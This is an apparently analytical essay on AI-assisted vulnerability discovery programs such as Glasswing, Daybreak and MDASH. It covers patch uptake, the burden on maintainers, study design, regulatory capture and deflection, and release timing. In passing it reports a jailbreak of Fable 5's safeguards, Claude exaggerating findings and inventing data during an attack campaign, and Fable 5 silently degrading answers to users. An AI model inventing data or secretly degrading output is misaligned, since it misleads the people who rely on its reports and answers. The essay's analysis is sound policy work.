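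Data on how quickly users installed a fix would help show whether it prevented attacks or attackers had no interest in the flaw. If attackers ignored a published flaw for months while most users still ran the old version, they probably weren't interested in it. If nearly everyone updated within days, as people tend to with browsers, the absence of attacks is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the fix.

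It is also early to judge the effect of the fixes. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing, Daybreak and MDASH each ran for only part of the half-year. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days for exploited flaws, so many attacks on flaws published in May or June would not yet be known. By Garrity's figures, the share of known exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. A successful head start for defenders would lower that share, but the fall is small and most of the fixes came later.

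The one exploited flaw shows that releasing a patch does not always protect users. The flaw was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and let a visitor without an account read the site's database. Ghost fixed it in February, two months before Glasswing launched. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May, researchers at the Chinese security firm QiAnXin detected attackers using the flaw to steal administrators' keys and add malicious code to articles. The code showed readers a fake human-verification test that tricked them into running a harmful command. The campaign compromised more than 700 sites. In June, another firm, SicuraNext, found that 17 of the compromised sites had updated to the latest version, and warned that updating does not remove malicious code already stored in articles.

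This flaw counts as a success if success is measured by the number of patches. Whether Anthropic's report did more good than harm depends on how the attackers learned of the flaw, which is not publicly known. If they found it themselves, the report protected every site that updated in time. If they learned of it from the fix, the report may have led to the attacks. Even then, an attacker who found the flaw first could have attacked every Ghost site before a fix existed.

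Attackers often learn from fixes. They can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainer repaired, then work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. In June Microsoft fixed a flaw in how the Windows kernel handles network traffic. It considered the flaw relatively unlikely to be exploited, but Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative warned that "every researcher and bug shop on the planet is reversing this patch", according to Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* (2026). Public announcements can also help attackers. In July a firm published details of a flaw in the core of WordPress, and attackers were using it within about a week, according to Ullrich's *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026).

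Users often update too slowly to avoid this. The rating firm Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026). That is slightly longer than the 80-day median in Garrity's data. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a typical organisation would often have patched too late.

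A program could raise p by searching the software that attackers target most. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in website publishing systems like Ghost, and devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls, were also frequent targets. wolfSSL (an encryption library), FreeRDP (remote-desktop software) and LibreOffice (an office suite) appear most often in the CVE list on Anthropic's dashboard. Attackers have been more active against other software, but all three are widely used, so the work may still be worthwhile.

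### Who deserves credit for the record updates

Software makers have been fixing more vulnerabilities. In Epoch AI's analysis of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project, severe CVEs rose in June to more than 3.5 times their previous monthly record. Epoch chose these organisations to exclude poor-quality reports from less reputable sources. Microsoft's monthly security updates, which contained about 100 fixes each a year earlier, show an even larger change.

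| 2026 update | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 163 |
| May | 137 |
| June | 206 |
| July | 622 |
| August | 419 |
| September | nearly 1,000 |
| October | over 1,400 |
| November | 1,093 |

The April figure comes from CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. The May to August figures come from The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery*, and the September and October figures come from Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The November figure comes from Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which gives a total for the year of more than 5,100. Counting rules vary, and Infosecurity Magazine counted 1,235 fixes in November and called it a record, even though Krebs had counted more in October.

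Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase, but not all of that AI came through a defender-first program. In May, Microsoft (2026) said that its own staff had found a larger share of the flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI tools that included its new scanning system, MDASH, and that outside researchers using AI had found others. Because Microsoft is also a Glasswing partner, its monthly totals mix discoveries from MDASH, Mythos Preview and models that anyone could buy. The clearest figure is the 16 flaws that Microsoft credited to MDASH in May, about 12% of that month's fixes. Security Boulevard (2026) took them as proof that the system was working in production.

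Some of the growth would have happened without any of these programs. The April update came only a week after the Glasswing launch. Partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, but Microsoft also needed time to write and test the fixes. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that the flood of good AI-assisted reports at curl began around March. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the jump in severe CVEs, but that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of it too. The Glasswing publicity may well have encouraged that interest, in which case the program led to some fixes by people who never had access to its model.

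It is also unclear how much the extra fixes reduced attacks. By October Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in the year, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, according to Krebs on Security. Across all software makers, CISA had listed 217 of the year's roughly 95,000 CVEs by November (the match with the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger is a coincidence). Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". He may be right, but CISA's list can't settle the question because it leaves out dangerous flaws that were fixed before any attacker found them.

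Larger updates can also slow installation. Companies often test individual fixes before installing them across a network, to check that they don't break other software. Krebs on Security reports that experts see the record updates as a strain on the teams who do this testing. If testing takes longer, a smaller share of users gets each fix in time, including the fixes for the few flaws that attackers will exploit.

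### The cost to maintainers

The burden of these programs on volunteers who maintain open-source software is mostly time. In May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg (quoted in Willison, 2026). Stenberg added that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The reports were better than ever, which made them slower to deal with. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each takes hours or days to assess and few include a fix, though writing one is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

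Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, apologised to curl contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The project then stopped accepting security reports during July so that its maintainers could rest, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Such a pause may be necessary, but it delays the report of any serious flaw found that month.

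OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, has had a similar experience. It received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's article in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published CVE. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to rule out an exploit than to demonstrate one. If each report took one working day, 70 a month would occupy more than three full-time engineers.

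Anthropic acknowledged the problem in May, reporting that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It also reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws in its open-source program. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code. These figures are Anthropic's own, but if they are roughly right, having staff to do the repairs mattered more than having the best model.

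In March, before Glasswing launched, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from donors including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to help projects handle reports of flaws, according to volny.centrum.cz. Anthropic later formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort and process the reports. Split evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, $12.5 million would come to about $18,000 each, enough for a few months of an engineer's time at most.

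Developers can also do more of the work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran MDASH on six open-source projects and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. According to volny.centrum.cz, there were 9,791 raw findings, and each checked report came with a proposed fix. Maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported bugs by 15 November. OpenAI's Patch the Planet had developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them, according to *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*.

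The 56% and 69% rates are far above the 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched, but they aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's pilot was tiny, and OpenAI's figure starts from finished patches, so it leaves out findings that never led to one. OpenAI's work can also burden maintainers. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Stenberg's team was then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Still, a report with a tested fix probably takes a maintainer less work than one without.

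### How to measure additionality

Comparing projects that a developer scanned with similar ones that it didn't would directly show what a program adds. Comparing the existing groups would mislead, because Anthropic chose important projects, which also attract more attackers and more people searching for vulnerabilities. A better study would pair projects of similar size, popularity, programming language and security history, then scan a randomly chosen one from each pair first and the other six months or a year later. The delay would do little harm, since the developer can't scan everything at once.

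Projects in the second group should still receive reports from everyone else, as they would have without the program. The researchers would compare how many flaws attackers used in each group, how quickly users installed fixes and how many hours maintainers spent. Counting CVEs would be a mistake, because scanning would itself raise the number found in the first group.

The main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose that each year attackers exploit a new flaw in 1% of unscanned projects, and that scanning halves this to 0.5%. A study would need about 4,700 scanned projects and as many unscanned ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had scanned just over 1,000 by May.

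A smaller study could instead measure how soon someone else would have fixed each flaw. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws would suit this study because the company's ledger can show when it had already recorded many of them. Researchers could count how many flaws in the backlog other people find and fix each month. If others fixed 5% of the remaining flaws a month, half would still be open after about 13 months, and a prompt report would protect users much sooner. If they fixed 30% a month, half would be fixed in about two months, and the program would add far less. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which gives a first hint of the rate, but calculating it would require knowing how long Anthropic had held all its other findings.

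Neither study would isolate the value of giving defenders early access to a restricted model. That would require a side-by-side test of Mythos Preview and the best generally available model, which Mozilla has not published. Finding a flaw would count as a benefit of early access only if the public model missed it or found it much later.

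## Whether the programs deflect or shape regulation

Critics who link these programs to regulation often make three accusations at once. They say a developer uses the programs to deflect binding rules, and that it may also spread alarm about AI to obtain rules that favour large firms like itself, which economists call regulatory capture. The third, milder accusation is that it cooperates with officials to win their goodwill, hoping for contracts or lenient treatment. A company could do each of these at different times, but it can hardly use one program to argue both that a law is unnecessary and that it is urgently needed.

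| Accusation | What the company would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Cite its program as a reason to reject a specific duty, and do less once the threat of a law fades | Support for a binding rule that demands more than the program does |
| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that cost smaller or open-weight rivals more than they cost the company | Exemptions for small rivals, or rules that restrain its own best products |
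| Seeking goodwill | Give officials early access and praise, and ask them for purchases or favours | Refusing officials something they want, at a cost to itself |

A company that sincerely feared its own models would also brief officials and support binding rules. The details of the rules a company asks for are therefore better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

### How voluntary action can pre-empt a law

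The standard economic account of deflection comes from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay for a political campaign, and if they do, both sides lobby over a binding standard. Consumers will campaign only if they expect to gain more than the campaign costs. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost.

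In a simplified version with invented numbers, safety measures range from level 0 to level 8, and each level is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $6 million. A campaign costs the public $20 million and has a 50% chance of producing a law that requires level 8. If it fails, the industry stays at whatever level it chose. Fighting the campaign costs the industry $5 million.

If the industry has already chosen level v, the public's expected gain from campaigning, in millions of dollars, is:

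0.5 × (8 − v) × 10 − 20

This is zero when v is 4, so the industry goes to level 4 and no further.

| | No voluntary action | Voluntary action at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public campaign? | Yes | No |
| Average level of safety | 4 | 4 |
| Benefit to the public, after campaign costs | $20 million | $40 million |
| Cost to the industry, including lobbying | $29 million | $24 million |

Both sides gain because they avoid the cost of a fight over regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which voluntary action makes everyone better off for this reason. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of a campaign changes what companies do.

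Security-washing can still harm the public even when the program does some good. Suppose people believe that a program provides level 4 when it provides level 1. They don't campaign, so they receive $10 million, when a campaign would have left them with $25 million on average. In this example, the public loses whenever the program actually provides less than level 4, because a campaign would then have been worth its cost.

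The public may also lose if the company drops its program once campaigners stop pushing for a law. Unlike a law, a voluntary program binds only the companies that adopt it. This matters a great deal for AI because the most dangerous system could come from a developer with no program. The model also assumes that the voluntary measures and the law provide the same thing. Early access for defenders does not replace independent testing or the power to block a release, but it might still make lawmakers feel that somebody is handling the problem.

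Pre-emption stops being worthwhile when a campaign becomes cheap. If campaigning cost only $10 million, the industry would have to reach level 6 to prevent it, at a cost of $36 million. It would do better to let the campaign go ahead, at an average cost of $29 million, and try to influence the law's content. A company might therefore start by deflecting regulation and later ask for it, so its support for a law today does not prove that its earlier program wasn't meant to deflect regulation.

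### The accusations and the replies

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture predates Glasswing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for state laws that were damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

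Dario Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to SB 53, an Anthropic-backed California law whose main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. His reply answers the claim about start-ups well, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic wanted rules that favored it over its large rivals.

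The argument resumed in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy demanded urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

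Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other people look for the same attackers. That justified some doubt about the details. LeCun's accusation had weaker support, and his employer had a large stake in open models. Anthropic's report recommended better safeguards, sharing information about threats and using AI for defence, and did not propose restrictions on open models. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, which the company would have had little reason to include if it wanted to cause panic.

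After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sacks said the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. A few weeks later he wrote that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for releasing a cyber model that defenders would "actually get to use". The implied complaint, that defenders couldn't use Mythos, is rather different from the first, since defenders lose little by waiting for a model whose maker has exaggerated its abilities.

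The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more carefully that restricted access concentrates power by leaving a few companies and agencies in control of the best models, whatever anyone's motives, while governments neglect patching and old infrastructure. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that less friendly companies could exploit the precedent. One example is Fable 5, which at first gave worse answers, without notice to users, when it detected attempts to train smaller models on its output. Anthropic apologised and made these restrictions visible within two days. The episode shows how a company can hinder rivals in the name of safety without a regulator's help.

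Other critics complained of too little public control. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen to release the model, and that people were therefore "relieved" when they should have been protected. Marcus had similarly praised Anthropic's restraint while asking for government oversight. New York's and California's laws required developers to disclose information about their models, but did not let officials halt a release. The European Union's AI Act required developers to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much. Just Security proposed letting regulators test a model, pause its release, and perhaps license the largest training runs.

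Someone can accept this criticism and still view Anthropic's decision favourably. The criticism is hard to answer by improving the program, because even an excellent program would depend on the company's willingness to run it.

### From a voluntary program to export controls

If the programs were meant to keep the government away, they failed quickly. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their cyber models and were arranging access for federal agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By early May, the White House was considering formal reviews of new models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model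 from roughly 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to their models.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary program for testing advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right" and spoke of getting cyber tools to trusted defenders (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

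Ten days later, the government effectively stopped a model anyway. Anthropic had just publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Amazon told officials that it knew of a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic did not comply, for reasons that were unclear. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

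The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Rinehart calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" because companies were still legally free to release models but in practice needed official approval.

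Congress and the states were also moving toward regulation. During the summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office cited the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the export controls on them, to support a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. His office treated the models' abilities as a reason to regulate, whereas deflection would require lawmakers to conclude that less regulation was needed.

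California's legislature passed SB 813, which would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. New York required large developers to register from November 2026, before the RAISE Act takes effect in January, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

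OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three weeks later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord fits deflection better than any of the defender-first programs do, because it covers some of the same ground as the proposed laws. But Trump wanted it at least as much as the companies did, and two of the signatories kept asking for binding rules.

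Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By the end of the month, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, and both pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing or releases (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). They were using their voluntary restraint as an argument for regulation.

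### Did the companies use the programs to argue against rules?

Governments intervened, so deflection did not work, but a company could still have tried it. A better test of whether any did is what the companies told lawmakers, especially whether they cited Glasswing, Trusted Access or Daybreak when lawmakers were discussing a specific duty.

OpenAI's April policy paper, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), centres on Trusted Access. In it, OpenAI argued against limiting powerful models to a very small number of approved partners, which reads like a criticism of Glasswing. The company asked for faster sharing of threat information and a government hub to coordinate defence, and proposed that users of the most permissive models verify their identity and accept monitoring. It proposed no new legal duties for developers. This omission is consistent with deflection, but a paper about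 equipping defenders would not necessarily discuss such duties.

In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, cited Daybreak and Trusted Access in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Lehane (2026) asked for "strategic compute", a government-controlled supply of chips, data centres and electricity for running advanced models, and compared it to the national petroleum reserve. He took no position on regulation in the letter.

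Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, argues that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, citing the "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" that Mythos Preview had found. This is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that the programs deflect regulation. Anthropic was also using a doubtful number to influence policy, since "thousands" still depended on projection or on the partners' unverified totals.

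OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025, almost a year before Trusted Access began, Lehane said that companies should have an incentive to cooperate with federal rules because they would then not "have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In September 2026 he endorsed four California bills, some of which he acknowledged OpenAI had previously declined to support. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) applied the argument for Daybreak to lawmakers, writing that they, like defenders, have only limited time to act.

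A company might act this way because it had changed its mind as AI became more capable and agents caused serious incidents. Under the pre-emption model, a company that once hoped to avoid regulation and now thinks a law is coming would act the same way. OpenAI's statements are consistent with both explanations. If it supports a strong bill when a weaker alternative has a chance of passing, that might be evidence that it has changed its mind.

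The clearest argument that the programs make regulation less necessary comes from a think tank, though AI developers can benefit from it too. In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, Tews (2026) used a change to Glasswing's information-sharing rules to argue that industry must lead.

Lobbying records provide little more evidence of whether the programs deflect or shape regulation. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026). Spending by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties, according to *Boom in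 Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). But Meta, which runs none of the programs discussed here, spent $5.9 million in that quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Federal disclosure forms list the topics and bills that lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took or whether anyone mentioned Glasswing.

Campaign money is better evidence of what its donors want. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that helped fund the campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Another group, Leading the Future, attacked Bores, and he lost. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) describes Leading the Future as linked to OpenAI. That link is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's support for state laws, but it has no visible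 connection to Daybreak.

None of these public documents cites a defender-first program as a reason to reject a specific duty. But the companies chose to publish most of them, and a company would be more likely to make an unpopular argument in private, such as at the April briefings. Anthropic's response to a federal consultation on the security of AI agents can't settle the question either, because Anthropic sent it on 9 March, a month before Glasswing began. A systematic search of later consultation responses and testimony could still find an example. Searching those from Google and Microsoft would be especially useful, because little is known about whether or how they use their programs in lobbying.

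On present evidence, deflecting regulation is the weakest of the three accusations against Anthropic. The accusation is somewhat more plausible for OpenAI before the summer of 2026, though the evidence concerns the company's general politics more than its cyber program.

### Shaping the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI plainly want to influence regulation, since both have published detailed proposals. Whether this amounts to regulatory capture depends on who would benefit from those proposals.

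Anthropic's proposal (2026) would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a research budget of $200 million would be exempt even if it trained a very powerful model. OpenAI likewise wants rules for a "handful" of well-funded laboratories, and says safety law should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. These exemptions are strong evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, in which the victims are start-ups.

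The rules could still favour the largest of the covered companies. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a developer that had just crossed the $500 million line, but less than 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Developers that release open weights might also find it harder to satisfy a regulator, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, made the general point that a company benefits from regulation that hinders its competitors.

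Anthropic's framework would legally require outside organisations with privileged access to a model, such as participants in programs like Glasswing, to meet security standards. It also proposes that the government fund an agency able to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as now, and set binding patching schedules for operators of critical infrastructure. Both measures might relieve the bottleneck that has left so many of Anthropic's findings unfixed, but taxpayers and operators would bear much of the cost of handling AI companies' reports. That may be a sensible way to pay for public security, and it would also benefit the companies.

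In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill turned general principles from the June framework into legal text.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Its draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Would override state frontier-safety laws, including SB 53 and RAISE |
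| Independent evaluators | Suggested exploring licences, ratings and random assignment to developers | Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licensing standards |
| Blocking a model | Offered several options, one of which was to require a lawsuit | Only the Commerce Department could act, and only through a federal court |
| Threshold for blocking | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

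Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He noted that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. The bill would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed reached the bill's damage threshold.

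The bill was stronger in some respects. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill when other leading developers had not, but thought it should have gone further than the FRONTIER Act.

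Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft was a starting point for discussion and the damage threshold came from California law. He promised to revise the section on state laws and defended the courts' role in protecting against abuse. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a court weighing ordinary costs and benefits is the wrong safeguard when a mistake could be irreversible.

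Bullock suggested a plausible motive for the weaker enforcement powers. A president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger powers, and Anthropic had already lost its best models for 18 days. But Anthropic had listed the court route among its options before the June controls, so that loss can't be the whole explanation.

The draft supports the accusation that Anthropic tries to shape the rules in its own interest. It most obviously protects the company's freedom from state governments and a hostile administration, more than an advantage over start-ups. That differs from the usual idea of capture, but it could be just as bad for the public. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws may be worse than no federal law. In the pre-emption model, such a law would end the campaign at a low level of safety and prevent states from going further.

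Glasswing probably helped Anthropic get these ideas heard. Rinehart recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". Any company with a strikingly capable model would have gained some of that influence, with or without a program for defenders, so it is hard to say how much Glasswing added.

### Cooperation and government goodwill

The best evidence that OpenAI sought goodwill is Lehane's letter in May. In it, Lehane presented Daybreak as a service to national defence and asked Congress to provide computing capacity for agencies to run advanced models. The request may well be in the public interest, since a government that can't run the best defensive tools is at a disadvantage. But OpenAI sells such models, and the added capacity would also make its largest potential customer better able to buy from it.

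Anthropic has courted officials too, and in this case its desire for political approval improved Glasswing. In May Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company about the confidentiality agreements that had stopped the program's members from sharing flaws. Anthropic loosened them, and *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from his office, called on other companies to do the same. The change brought Anthropic some favourable publicity and gave defenders a freedom they should probably have had from the start.

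Goodwill gave Anthropic little protection. It had restricted Mythos Preview, briefed Congress and helped agencies obtain the model, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The government still imposed export controls two months after the Glasswing launch, after a warning from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic. No comparable order against GPT‑5.5 is publicly known, although Sacks considered it about as capable and OpenAI had released it widely. The two cases differ because officials were worried about a specific jailbreak of Fable 5. But Hyperdimensional argues that the administration's hostility to Anthropic affected how it reacted, and a company can't easily remove such hostility by helping defenders.

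Anthropic had also refused to change its Pentagon contract to permit "all lawful use" of its models, a change that a company interested only in official favour would have accepted. The administration responded by trying to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

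## Whether a head start for defenders justifies release

A developer that wants to release a model able to attack software can cite its defender-first program as a reason the release will do little harm. This argument has four premises.

1. Defenders get the model before anyone else.
2. They use the time to fix enough of the important flaws.
3. Once the public has the model, safeguards stop people from misusing it.
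4. Rivals would soon release something similar anyway, so waiting longer would achieve little.

Fixing flaws and adding safeguards partly substitute for each other. Suppose that criminals with unrestricted use of a model would do $1 billion of damage to the world's software in its current state. Suppose also that a head start would let defenders prevent 20% of that damage, and that safeguards on the public version would prevent 95% of the rest.

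| | No head start | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model without safeguards | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| Criminals face the safeguards | $50 million | $40 million |

The head start saves another $10 million if the safeguards work, but $200 million if criminals get an equally capable model without safeguards. It therefore mainly protects against someone else's model without safeguards, or against the failure of the developer's own safeguards, which makes it a weak argument for the developer's own release.

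### Anthropic's 63 days

At the Glasswing launch, Anthropic cited its rivals' progress as a reason to help defenders quickly, but made wider release depend on safeguards. It planned to try these first on a less dangerous Opus model. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that it had not released a Mythos-class model to the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

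| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Restricted preview of Mythos begins | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic says no company has adequate safeguards | 45 |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 | 63 |
| 6 July | Disclosure window closes for a flaw reported on launch day | 90 |

Defenders therefore had a head start of 63 days, less than the 90 days Anthropic normally gives a maintainer to fix a single flaw. The release came only 18 days after the May statement. Defenders had even less time to fix most flaws, because Anthropic reported them after launch day. As of 22 May, Anthropic had not yet told anyone about 827 serious flaws it had confirmed, and maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws it had reported.

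The head start also has to give users time to update before attackers study the patches. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows kernel flaw. If attackers could use such a model freely, users would have very little time to install each fix.

The earliest firm date for a head start from Mythos Preview is 25 March, when OpenBSD issued its fix, 76 days before the release of Fable 5. The public record is otherwise vague: Anthropic wrote in April that it had used the model "over the past few weeks", and in May that it had been scanning for "the last few months". One could instead count from February, when Anthropic was already scanning open-source code, which would make the head start between 101 and 128 days, longer than the disclosure window. But the results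 that Anthropic announced in February came from Opus 4.6. Scanning before the launch also helped only the maintainers whom Anthropic told and the partners who already had the model.

A better reply is that Anthropic never promised to wait for patches. Its stated condition for release was safeguards, so the low number of patches doesn't show that it broke its word. The head start also may not have ended on 9 June. Anthropic set up Fable 5 to pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing's members. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing security work. On this view, the 63 days matter only if somebody gets past the safeguards.

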